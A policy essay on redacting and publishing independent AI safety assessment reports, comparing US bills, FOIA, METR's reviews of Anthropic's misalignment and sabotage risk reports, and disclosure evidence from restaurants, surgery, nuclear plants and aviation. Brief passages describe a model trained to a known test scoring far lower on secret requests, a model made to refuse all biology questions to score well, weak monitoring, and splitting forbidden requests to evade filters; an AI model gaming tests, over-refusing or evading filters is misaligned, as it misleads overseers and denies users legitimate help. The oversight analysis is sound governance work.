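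The last row of the table is the most open to dispute. Developer D, whose model the assessor refused, could argue that the refusal is a trade secret because a rival would profit by telling D's customers. That argument would make almost any bad news a trade secret. The explanation for the refusal, however, may contain real secrets. American law can protect knowledge of what doesn't work, such as costly research showing that a training method fails. The assessor could therefore publish the refusal but withhold the engineering details that explain it.

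Some information should be disclosed even if it qualifies as a trade secret, because a company can profit from keeping its customers uninformed as well as its rivals. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts how American Airlines supplied other airlines with a booking program that put American's own flights at the top of the results, even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president defended the ranking as the competitive reason for building the system. The ranking rule was presumably worth more while travel agents didn't know about it, so it might well have qualified as a trade secret.

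### Commercial secrecy and public safety

A developer can give up its own trade secrets, but it can't consent on everyone's behalf to the release of instructions for a weapon. Such instructions may also need to stay secret for longer. Rivals may care about a model's size for a year or two, while a conversation in which a model correctly explains how to recover a virus could be dangerous for decades, even after the developer has closed.

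A flaw can remain dangerous after one developer fixes it. Once developer A's filter works, splitting a forbidden request across several messages no longer works on A's model, but it might still work on developer B's. The assessor tests both models, so it is more likely than A to know whether B's is vulnerable.

Each redaction therefore needs its own stated reason. If the assessor marks both A's training method and the 18 successful conversations "confidential", a regulator who rereads the report in three years can't tell which is now safe to release. The two decisions also require different expertise. A can explain what a rival would do with its training method, but judging the conversations takes a biologist with no stake in A's reputation.

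### Four redaction clauses

The American laws and bills differ in who may cut text, on what grounds, and whether readers get an explanation.

**Redaction rules for assessors' reports**

| | Ohio H.B. 628 | Virginia SB 384, as introduced | California SB 813, as signed | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the cuts | IVO | IVO | IVO | Developer, in the public version |
| Standard | IVO's good-faith judgement | None stated | "Necessary" | "Reasonably necessary" |
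| Business grounds | Trade secrets, competitively sensitive information | Trade secrets, sensitive business information | Trade secrets | Trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms |
| Explanation for readers | None | None | Character and justification, if published | Character and justification |
| Full copy for the regulator | Unclear | Unclear | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Keeping the records | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |

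All four also allow redactions for security, though their wording varies. The extra business grounds in Ohio and Virginia matter most for facts like D's refusal. The refusal is probably not a trade secret, but it easily counts as "competitively sensitive", as does the fact that A's critical fix is 303 days old. An Ohio IVO could use that term to redact much of what a legislator would want to read.

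Ohio's bill also sets a low threshold. The IVO only has to decide in good faith that publication "would risk revealing" protected information, so an official who objected would have to show that the IVO was dishonest, not just wrong. Virginia's bill states no standard, which might have been stricter in practice because the licensing agency could have decided for itself whether information was sensitive.

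Ohio's attorney general might not get the full report. The bill provides that "nothing in this section" prohibits redaction, and the same section requires the IVO to file the report, so an IVO could argue that it may redact the filed copy too. But elsewhere the bill has an advisory council publish redacted versions, which suggests that the drafters expected the state to hold fuller ones. The attorney general could settle this by prescribing two versions of the form.

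California's wording is tighter but has a similar gap. SB 813 as signed lets an IVO redact the documents it provides to the state. The IVO must describe and justify its redactions "in any published version", but the law doesn't require anyone to publish one. An IVO could therefore file a redacted report without explaining the redactions, as long as the report stayed unpublished.

Neither state limits the clause to *developers'* secrets, so an IVO could call its own tests a trade secret and leave them out of the summary of its methods. That summary is one of only three things California requires the report to contain.

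The US House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act has the best safeguards. The IVO would send its full report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit what the regulator reads. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask for a review. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide and could read the redacted text in private. A developer that redacted too much would breach its duty to publish and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

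When a developer redacts its own publications, such as its safety framework, it would have to explain the cuts, keep the missing text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. (The draft is not quite consistent. A separate clause on compliance audits gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted report.)

Journalists and researchers could not ask for a review under the bill. If the Under Secretary made the complaint, the Under Secretary would also judge it.

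### What happens after the report is filed

A report filed with a government becomes a government record that anyone may request. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) governs requests to federal agencies. Its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone outside the government.

For decades, many federal courts treated information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps every year. The lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because the likely harm to the shops wasn't substantial. A grocers'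 trade association appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor, six to three. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

Exemption 4 therefore protects much more than trade secrets. If D kept its refusal private and a federal regulator promised confidentiality, the exemption could cover the refusal even though it probably isn't a trade secret. Since 2016, an agency may withhold a record only if it also reasonably foresees harm from disclosure, but courts have disagreed about what counts as harm under Exemption 4.

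FOIA protects dangerous information less reliably. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy couldn't use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps and data about explosives stored at a base in Washington state, though it could still try other exemptions. An agency can withhold dangerous information only if an exemption covers it, and there might be none for a description of how to break the safeguards of a bankrupt company's model.

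The FRONTIER Act would avoid this by exempting assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials from FOIA altogether, with no end date. That covers the hazardous conversations, but also harmless summaries and secrets that have long since lost their value. (A requester might challenge the clause. Congress decided in 2009 that any new exemption must cite the exact paragraph of FOIA it relies on, and this one cites only the section.)

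FOIA doesn't apply to the states, which have their own public records laws. Ohio's protects trade secrets because other laws forbid their release. H.B. 628 adds no exemption for IVO reports or for information that is only "competitively sensitive". If our assessor filed everything with the attorney general, a competitor could request the parts that fall short of being trade secrets. The assessor would be safer cutting those parts before filing. The lack of an exemption may therefore keep information from the regulator without making any more of it public.

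### What an assessor can say about evidence it can't publish

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence on who can check redactions, partly because the terms changed from one review to the next. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

The problem was harder to spot in May. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted that Anthropic had relied on non-public evidence without marking any redactions. The four clauses above don't cover this because they regulate what someone removes from a document, so a company can avoid them by never including the evidence.

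For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of Anthropic's August report on whether its models might act on unintended aims. Their best guess was that the company was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

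The remark about monitoring is a model for other assessors. Readers learn from it which way to adjust their view, without seeing the removed examples. Without it, someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much. A notice that the company had removed some examples would not have shown whether they were reassuring or alarming.

It is harder to say which way redacted evidence points when it is ambiguous. In its November study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Such a table is a good substitute for the evidence when an assessor has reached a firm view. But in this case outside experts might have found an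 interpretation that both organisations had missed, and they would have needed the evidence itself to try.

An assessor can still publicly disagree with a company that controls the redactions. In a companion review, METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

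A report on several developers can make the same kind of statement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the four companies had no right to approve the industry-wide text. It stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. An annual report could open with a similar statement.

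### Whether the cuts were justified

Until October, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company then gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and gave up its veto over their published risk analysis. Giving up a veto matters less if a company can still remove most of the evidence, and Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information, which it used heavily in November.

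All of this depends on the company's consent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, covers redactions and outside review. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between late February and early July, and its August risk report lists the scope of redactions among the changes.

Anthropic's (2026) framework for governments, published in June, instead proposes a legal duty under which an independent evaluator would judge both the "appropriateness and materiality" of a developer's redactions. A redaction is appropriate if there is a good reason for it, and the withheld passage is material if it affects the conclusion. The withheld monitoring examples were evidently material, since they changed METR's view, but there may have been a good reason to withhold them. METR's redaction statements mainly address materiality, so the proposal would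 add a judgement of appropriateness, which readers don't usually get.

Under the framework, someone who reads only the public version of a risk report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar overall conclusion about the risk. The August report arguably meets this standard for the overall level of risk, because METR agreed with that assessment after reading the internal version. It does worse on the quality of the monitoring.

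The proposal would also make redactions harder to check by requiring evaluators to promise not to copy or retain confidential information. The state laws and bills compared above instead have the assessor keep records for years. An evaluator that retained nothing couldn't show a regulator in 2029 what it had relied on in 2026. One solution is for the developer to keep a sealed copy of the file while the assessor records its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone altered the file, its code would no longer match.

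### Published audits in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires public audit reports. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. The first large batch of reports appeared in late 2024.

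The company may remove confidential information from the public version, as well as anything that would seriously weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users. It must then send the complete report, with its reasons for the cuts, to the European Commission and its national regulator, so officials don't have to request it. The European act doesn't require the company to give those reasons to the public, whereas California's law and the FRONTIER Act call for an explanation in any published version. There is no obvious reason not to require both full reports for regulators and public explanations, since regulators need the text and readers need at least to know what kind of information is missing.

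In March 2025 a coalition of civil society groups examined the first risk assessments, which the platforms publish alongside their audits. The coalition complained, among other things, that the platforms disclosed too little data to show whether their safeguards worked. Checking only the redacted passages can't reveal data that a company never included. A fixed list of contents makes such omissions easier to see, because an assessor with nothing to put under "overdue remedial measures" has to leave a visible gap.

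### A report in layers

Our assessor could write one report and divide it into layers. The public would get the conclusions, the totals and a log of every redaction. The regulator would also get a confidential annex, numbered to match the log. The most hazardous material, such as the text of a conversation about making a weapon, would go in a sealed file at the assessor's office or a secure government laboratory instead of the annex. Ohio's bill would send the annual report to all 132 members of the legislature, and none of them needs that material.

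**How the assessor could divide five findings**

| Finding | Public report | Confidential annex | Later release |
|---|---|---|---|
| D's refused model | Two refusals in total | D's name and the reasons | D's name, if it misses its deadline for a fix |
| A's overdue biology fix | A's name, the type of harm and the missed deadline | How the trick works, in outline | The outline, once the trick fails on every client's model |
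| The 18 conversations | That they exist | Where the sealed file is | None unless specialists approve, with a review every five years |
| The score of 78 | One developer in five is past 60 | The score and the developer's name | When the developer retires the model, or after two years |
| How A built its filter | One sentence | The details the assessor relied on | After two years, unless A justifies a longer period |

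Each entry in the log would give the length of the cut, the reason for it, whose secret it protects and when someone will review it. It would also state whether the missing material raised or lowered the assessor's concern, as Jurkovic and colleagues did for Anthropic's monitoring. If these details would reveal the secret, the entry could give only the reason and the review date.

Someone other than the developer or the assessor should check the redactions. The developer wants to hide bad news, and an assessor that earns 47% of its income from A has a reason to let it. The regulator could appoint a small panel with a competition lawyer, a security specialist and a biologist, none of whom works for a developer or an assessor. Ohio's bill already lets the attorney general spend licence fees on auditing IVOs. The panel would read every redacted passage, restore those that were removed without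 good reason, and publish how often it did so. Because a disclosure can't be undone, the developer should have time to go to court before a restored passage is published.

American chemical regulation offers a precedent for both checking confidentiality claims and setting dates for them to expire. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must review most company claims that a chemical's identity is confidential, and at least a quarter of other confidentiality claims. Protection generally expires after ten years unless the company justifies it again. The act gives much weaker protection to health and safety studies than to manufacturing processes. Ten years is far too long for most AI secrets, but requiring the company to renew its claim is sensible, because otherwise an official has to remember to challenge it.

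The annex would need its own exemption from public records law, or assessors would have good reason to leave it nearly empty. The exemption should cover only the annex and the sealed file, and should end for each passage on that passage's release date. It would be narrower than the FRONTIER Act's exemption, and safer for developers than Ohio's approach, which doesn't mention one.

### Objections from developers and from transparency advocates

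Developers' most serious objection is that a government office holding their secrets would attract spies and hackers. The FRONTIER Act calls for secure submission of assessment reports and allows only officials who need its incident and internal-risk reports to see them. Leaks would still be possible, so the better protection is to put less in the annex. A regulator deciding whether A fixed its filter needs the test results and perhaps a description of the design, but not A's code.

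Developers can also object that describing a redaction may reveal what it hides, as METR found with some of Anthropic's redactions. California's law requires a description only as far as the reason for the redaction permits. This exception is fair but easy to abuse, so the review panel should check redactions without descriptions first.

Another complaint is that the state would be taking company property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. But a company had no such claim if the law already allowed disclosure when it handed over the data. A legislature should therefore set the release dates before the first assessment begins. The industry groups that the California committee quotes seem to accept that the law can require disclosure,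 since they want auditors to protect trade secrets "unless legally compelled to disclose".

Developers can stay out of a voluntary scheme if they dislike its terms. Strict review could therefore deter them in Ohio, where they would weigh the risk of disclosure against the legal protection they hoped to gain. This is much less of a concern under the FRONTIER Act, which would make assessment compulsory.

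Transparency advocates have the opposite worry, that too much will stay secret. The California committee observes that most AI systems remain "black boxes" whose design and effectiveness companies treat as trade secrets, which makes it hard for the public to judge whether they are being used legally and ethically. A confidential annex could make this worse, because the easiest way to settle an argument over an awkward sentence would be to move it there. Officials who read about a problem in the annex may feel they have dealt with it, as critics could say of the PCAOB's private findings, and the people who use the product can't tell whether the officials did anything.

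The advocates are right about the temptation, but abolishing the annex would probably leave the regulator knowing less and the public knowing no more, since developers would show assessors less and assessors would write less down. It would be better for the law to list facts that cannot go in the annex. The list should include the number of refusals and of overdue critical fixes, every access request a developer turned down, and any case where the withheld evidence left the assessor more worried than the public evidence would.

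## Whether publishing inspection results improves safety

Publishing an inspection report makes AI safer only if somebody reads it, understands it and acts on it, and the developer responds by improving its model. People who argue about redaction usually assume that publishing more would improve safety. Suppose one in five of developer A's business customers reads our assessor's report, half of those readers understand it, and a fifth of those who understand it would change supplier because A hasn't fixed its biology flaw. A would lose 2% of its business customers, and might decide that losing them costs less than fixing the flaw.

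One argument for confidentiality is that it helps assessors learn about problems. Employees have a reason to keep quiet about a mistake if they expect it to be published under their company's name. If the assessor withholds the name, they may talk, and other companies can learn from the mistake.

If the case for publication is right, safety should improve once results become public, especially where readers can easily switch to an alternative. The case for confidentiality could also be right, in which case people should report more problems when they are protected, and other organisations should fix the same problems before anyone gets hurt.

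**Four schemes that tested these ideas**

| Scheme | Does it name anyone? | Who could act | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades, Los Angeles | Yes, in the window | Diners | Revenue followed the grades, but the effect on illness is in dispute |
| Heart surgery results, New York and Pennsylvania | Yes, hospitals and surgeons | Patients, referring doctors, health insurers | Surgeons operated on healthier patients |
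| Nuclear plant ratings | Only in private | The plant's owner and its insurer | Plants improved greatly, with no comparison group |
| Aviation safety reports | Not the people involved | Airports, airlines, the regulator | Many warnings, but no measured effect on accidents |

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a standard hygiene grade card to display in the window. The county had inspected kitchens for years, so the main change was that diners could now see the result. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), studied 13,544 restaurants before and after the change. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue had not varied with hygiene before the cards, but restaurants with an A now earned about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the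 rest of California.

The fall in illness was the most important finding, because inspectors could have raised the scores just by marking more generously. Daniel Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined over 700,000 inspections in ten places, and the Transparency Policy Project summarises two of its findings as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the 20% figure but showed that it is unreliable. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. A huge salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by one egg ranch, had struck Southern California just before grading began, and cases were already falling across the region. Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, yet its salmonella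 rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. From 1997 to 1999, the rate fell by 46% in Orange County and 41% in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis as if the other Southern Californian counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found an "effect" of about the same size there. When they corrected the statistical model and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect of grading disappeared.

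Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, defended their conclusion but accepted that the fall was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That could have happened, for instance if chains cleaned up all their kitchens at once, but the outbreak is a better explanation because grading's effect on nearby counties can't explain why salmonella was falling before 1998.

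Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on scores and revenue, so diners probably did read, understand and act on the cards. But nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill as a result. This matters for policy because nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have adopted grading since the 2003 study, and people cited the illness figure in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho and colleagues found.

Where readers see a result also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning cut it by another 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to get a second. Ohio would post its reports on a government website, which few people visit when choosing an AI product.

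### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added each surgeon's. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the databases don't record, so turning away the patients most likely to die would improve a surgeon's score.

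Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared trends in the two states with those elsewhere. They also followed all patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, because surgeons couldn't control who was in that group.

Patients receiving bypass surgery in the two states became 4% to 5% less ill than those elsewhere, measured by the hospital care they had needed in the previous year, but heart attack patients did not. Among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, the share who returned with heart failure rose by just over two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. Healthier patients did slightly better, but spending rose for both groups. Dranove and colleagues concluded that publication had harmed patients overall, at least in the short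 run. They cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons admitted that the report cards had made them more selective.

One clear benefit of publication was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, where care was probably better. Earlier studies in New York found dramatic improvements in care, but they counted only patients who had surgery, so they would have missed harm to those whom surgeons turned away. The 2003 study's data end in 1994, so they can't show whether later improvements made up for the harm.

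Keeping the results private might not have been better, because it could have prevented the improvement in quality as well as the harm from patient selection. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post that reviews two studies, concludes that report cards change patient selection and quality only when the public can see them.

An AI developer could do the equivalent of avoiding sick patients by making its model refuse every question about biology. The model would score very well on a test of hazardous requests, but nurses and students would get no help with biology. An assessor that publishes the refusal rate for dangerous requests should therefore also publish the rate for harmless ones.

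Developers can also train a model to pass a known test, an option surgeons did not have. Suppose developer C's model refuses 70% of a published set of 200 dangerous requests, and the next version refuses 98%. The assessor then tries 200 new, secret requests of the same kind, and the model refuses only 74%, so most of the apparent improvement came from learning the test. The assessor should publish both figures and replace the secret set regularly, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers may be able to read the requests in its logs.

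Leslie similarly warned that health insurers, if graded, might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria weren't right for their customers (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

### Private ratings for nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, review each plant about every two years and give it a numerical rating.

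The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2025) by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) says that INPO keeps the detailed inspection results for each plant private, though companies share lessons from accidents and equipment failures with one another. The inspection team briefs the chief executive of the company that runs the plant, and the company may not pass the inspection report to outsiders. INPO argues that staff speak frankly only if they know it will use what they say "privately and constructively".

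Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) also gets the reports, and the results affect companies' premiums. NEIL insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). A company with a bad rating therefore can't easily find an insurer that hasn't seen it. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) says that suspending a member would limit its ability to get insurance, though INPO had never needed to suspend one.

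In the early 1980s a typical nuclear plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91% and most plants had none. But these figures come from INPO itself. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no plants without private ratings to compare them with. Stricter regulation and better equipment may explain much of the improvement.

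The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its ratings confidential, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also inspects the same plants for legal compliance and publishes the results by name. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the 95 reactors received the top mark. The public can see which five fell short but learns almost nothing about differences among the other 90, which INPO's ratings may capture. If a company doesn't report a breach that it should have, INPO must make sure the NRC hears about it.

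INPO sometimes names a plant to the rest of the industry. In 2002 it sent a report on serious damage to the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, and every American nuclear station acted on the report's recommendations. Private reviews had not prevented the damage, but they let INPO check afterwards that other plants had learned from it.

### Aviation reports without names

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA (2021) recounts that the crew told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines.

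Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have been able to send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System rather than to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA then removes the identifying details, destroys the original and adds some of the reports to a public database. Someone who broke a rule unintentionally can usually avoid a fine or suspension by reporting it within ten days, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident, or the FAA had found another violation by that person in the previous five years.

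The FAA's *AC 00-46E* (2011) justifies anonymity on the grounds that it should increase the flow of safety information. Reports rose from about 400 a month at first to 8,841 in 2023. The increase is consistent with confidentiality encouraging reports, but air traffic also grew, filing became easier, and protection from punishment may have mattered more than anonymity.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of how safe flying is. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic stopped much of the world's air travel. An AI assessor that invited confidential reports would have the same problem, because a rise in their number could mean that developers had become more careless or that their employees had become more willing to talk.

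By the end of 2023, NASA had sent out 7,436 safety alerts. It can't order recipients to fix the problems, but many do. In 2023, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles International Airport, the airport promised to enlarge and move a painted "X". NASA had withheld the names of the people involved but named the airport so that the markings could be fixed. An AI assessor could likewise withhold the name of an engineer who reports a flaw and still tell the developer and the regulator which model has it.

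Copying the immunity would be harder. Immunity is valuable to pilots because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear being fired or sued by their employer, so a legislature would have to protect them from that.

### What AI companies did after public grades

Researchers have graded AI companies by name since 2023, so there is some direct evidence. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. In the first edition, ten developers averaged 37 out of 100, according to Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues. Six months later, the average for 14 developers was 58. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) found that developers had disclosed new information on an average of 16 indicators each. The researchers had asked the companies to prepare reports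 with this information, so the request may have contributed as much to the increase as the earlier scores did.

The gain didn't last, and the average score in the third edition was 40 (Stanford Report, 2025). Stricter criteria and newcomers such as xAI and Midjourney explain part of the fall, but nobody can say exactly how much because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also changed its method. Stanford Report concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on incentives across the industry. If public scores put strong pressure on companies, one would expect those incentives to matter more than each company's choice. The index also measures disclosure, and a company can disclose a great deal about an unsafe model.

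The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades safety practices more directly. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time and that risk assessment had improved slightly. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Rankings exaggerate such changes, since xAI's fall alone would have lifted Meta one place.

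The same edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave no company a grade above D+ for "existential safety", meaning preparation for the most extreme risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the seven reviewers accused companies of "moving the goalposts" by changing their safety commitments. So public grading has probably persuaded companies to answer more questions, but there is little sign that it makes them keep promises that have become burdensome.

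These grades can't show whether publishing results improves safety, because the companies also faced new laws and competitors during the same years. A regulator could run a better test by choosing half of all overdue remedial measures at random, naming the developers responsible for those at once, and waiting six months to name the rest. It would then compare how many measures in each half had been completed by the end of the six months.

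Our assessor's 40 measures would be far too few for this experiment, even if all of them were overdue. Suppose developers fixed 16 of the 20 measures published with names and 12 of the 20 published without. The difference would be 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 14, so chance could easily explain it. With 400 measures from several assessors and years, the standard error would fall to about 4.5 points, though it would be somewhat larger in practice because one company's decisions affect many measures. Developers would have to fix everything in both groups, so the experiment would delay only the publicity.

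### Why AI buyers are unlike diners

A diner who picks a dirty restaurant risks getting ill, but a business that buys access to a powerful model bears almost none of the risk that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon. So even a customer who fully understood our assessor's biology result would have little selfish reason to pay more for a safer model.

Customers have a reason to care about failures that hurt them, such as an AI agent that deletes files or leaks private records. Publishing named results on these failures could work much as restaurant grades did, if buyers saw a simple rating when choosing a product. For risks to people other than customers, the pressure has to come from someone with power over the developer, as it did in Gujarat, where the regulator could close a polluting plant.

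An insurer could supply some of that pressure if it had to pay for the harm. But a developer that can go without insurance, or choose an insurer that asks fewer questions, has less to fear from its insurer than a nuclear company has from NEIL. A legislature that wanted to copy the nuclear model would probably need to make insurance compulsory and give every insurer the same assessment of each developer.

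INPO says nuclear companies support it because an accident at one plant affects them all. The few leading AI developers have a similar reason to support inspections, because a disaster involving one model could bring restrictions on every developer. But nuclear companies compete only in some areas, while AI developers compete for the same customers and staff. They would be warier of letting a rival's engineers inspect their work, so outside assessors would have to do more of the inspecting.

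### Which readers need names

A combined report can be useful to legislators and standards bodies even if it names no developers. If developers across the state had fixed only two of five critical problems, a legislature could set a legal deadline for fixes without knowing which developers were responsible. If a standards body learned that models had reached the maximum score on seven of 30 tests, it could start replacing those tests.

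Researchers can follow trends in combined figures, but they need detailed records to find out whether a policy works. Jin and Leslie matched inspections to tax records by each restaurant's name and address. Dranove and colleagues needed records of individual patients to discover that surgeons were avoiding the sickest, which a state total would have hidden. Researchers don't need to publish the names, so a regulator could give them confidential access to such records.

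Buyers can't choose between developers B and D without knowing which one had the refused model. Investors also need names, although publication can come too late to give the market much new information. Audit firms' clients seem to have reacted to problems before the PCAOB published criticisms of the firms that it had kept private. In court, an injured person has to show that a particular developer failed to make a particular fix. A judge may be able to order the assessor to hand over its records, but the injured person first has to suspect that they contain relevant evidence.

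Ohio's list of verified products gives these readers only the names of products that passed. That can be enough if readers know that inspectors examined every product. In parts of Los Angeles County, restaurants received a grade card but could choose whether to display it, and Jin and Leslie found nearly the same improvement in hygiene there as where display was compulsory. Diners may have assumed that a restaurant with no card in its window had a poor grade, though restaurants may also have expected display to become compulsory soon. A buyer can't make a similar assumption about a model missing from Ohio's list, because its developer may never have applied. Buyers could learn much more from the same list if assessment were compulsory.
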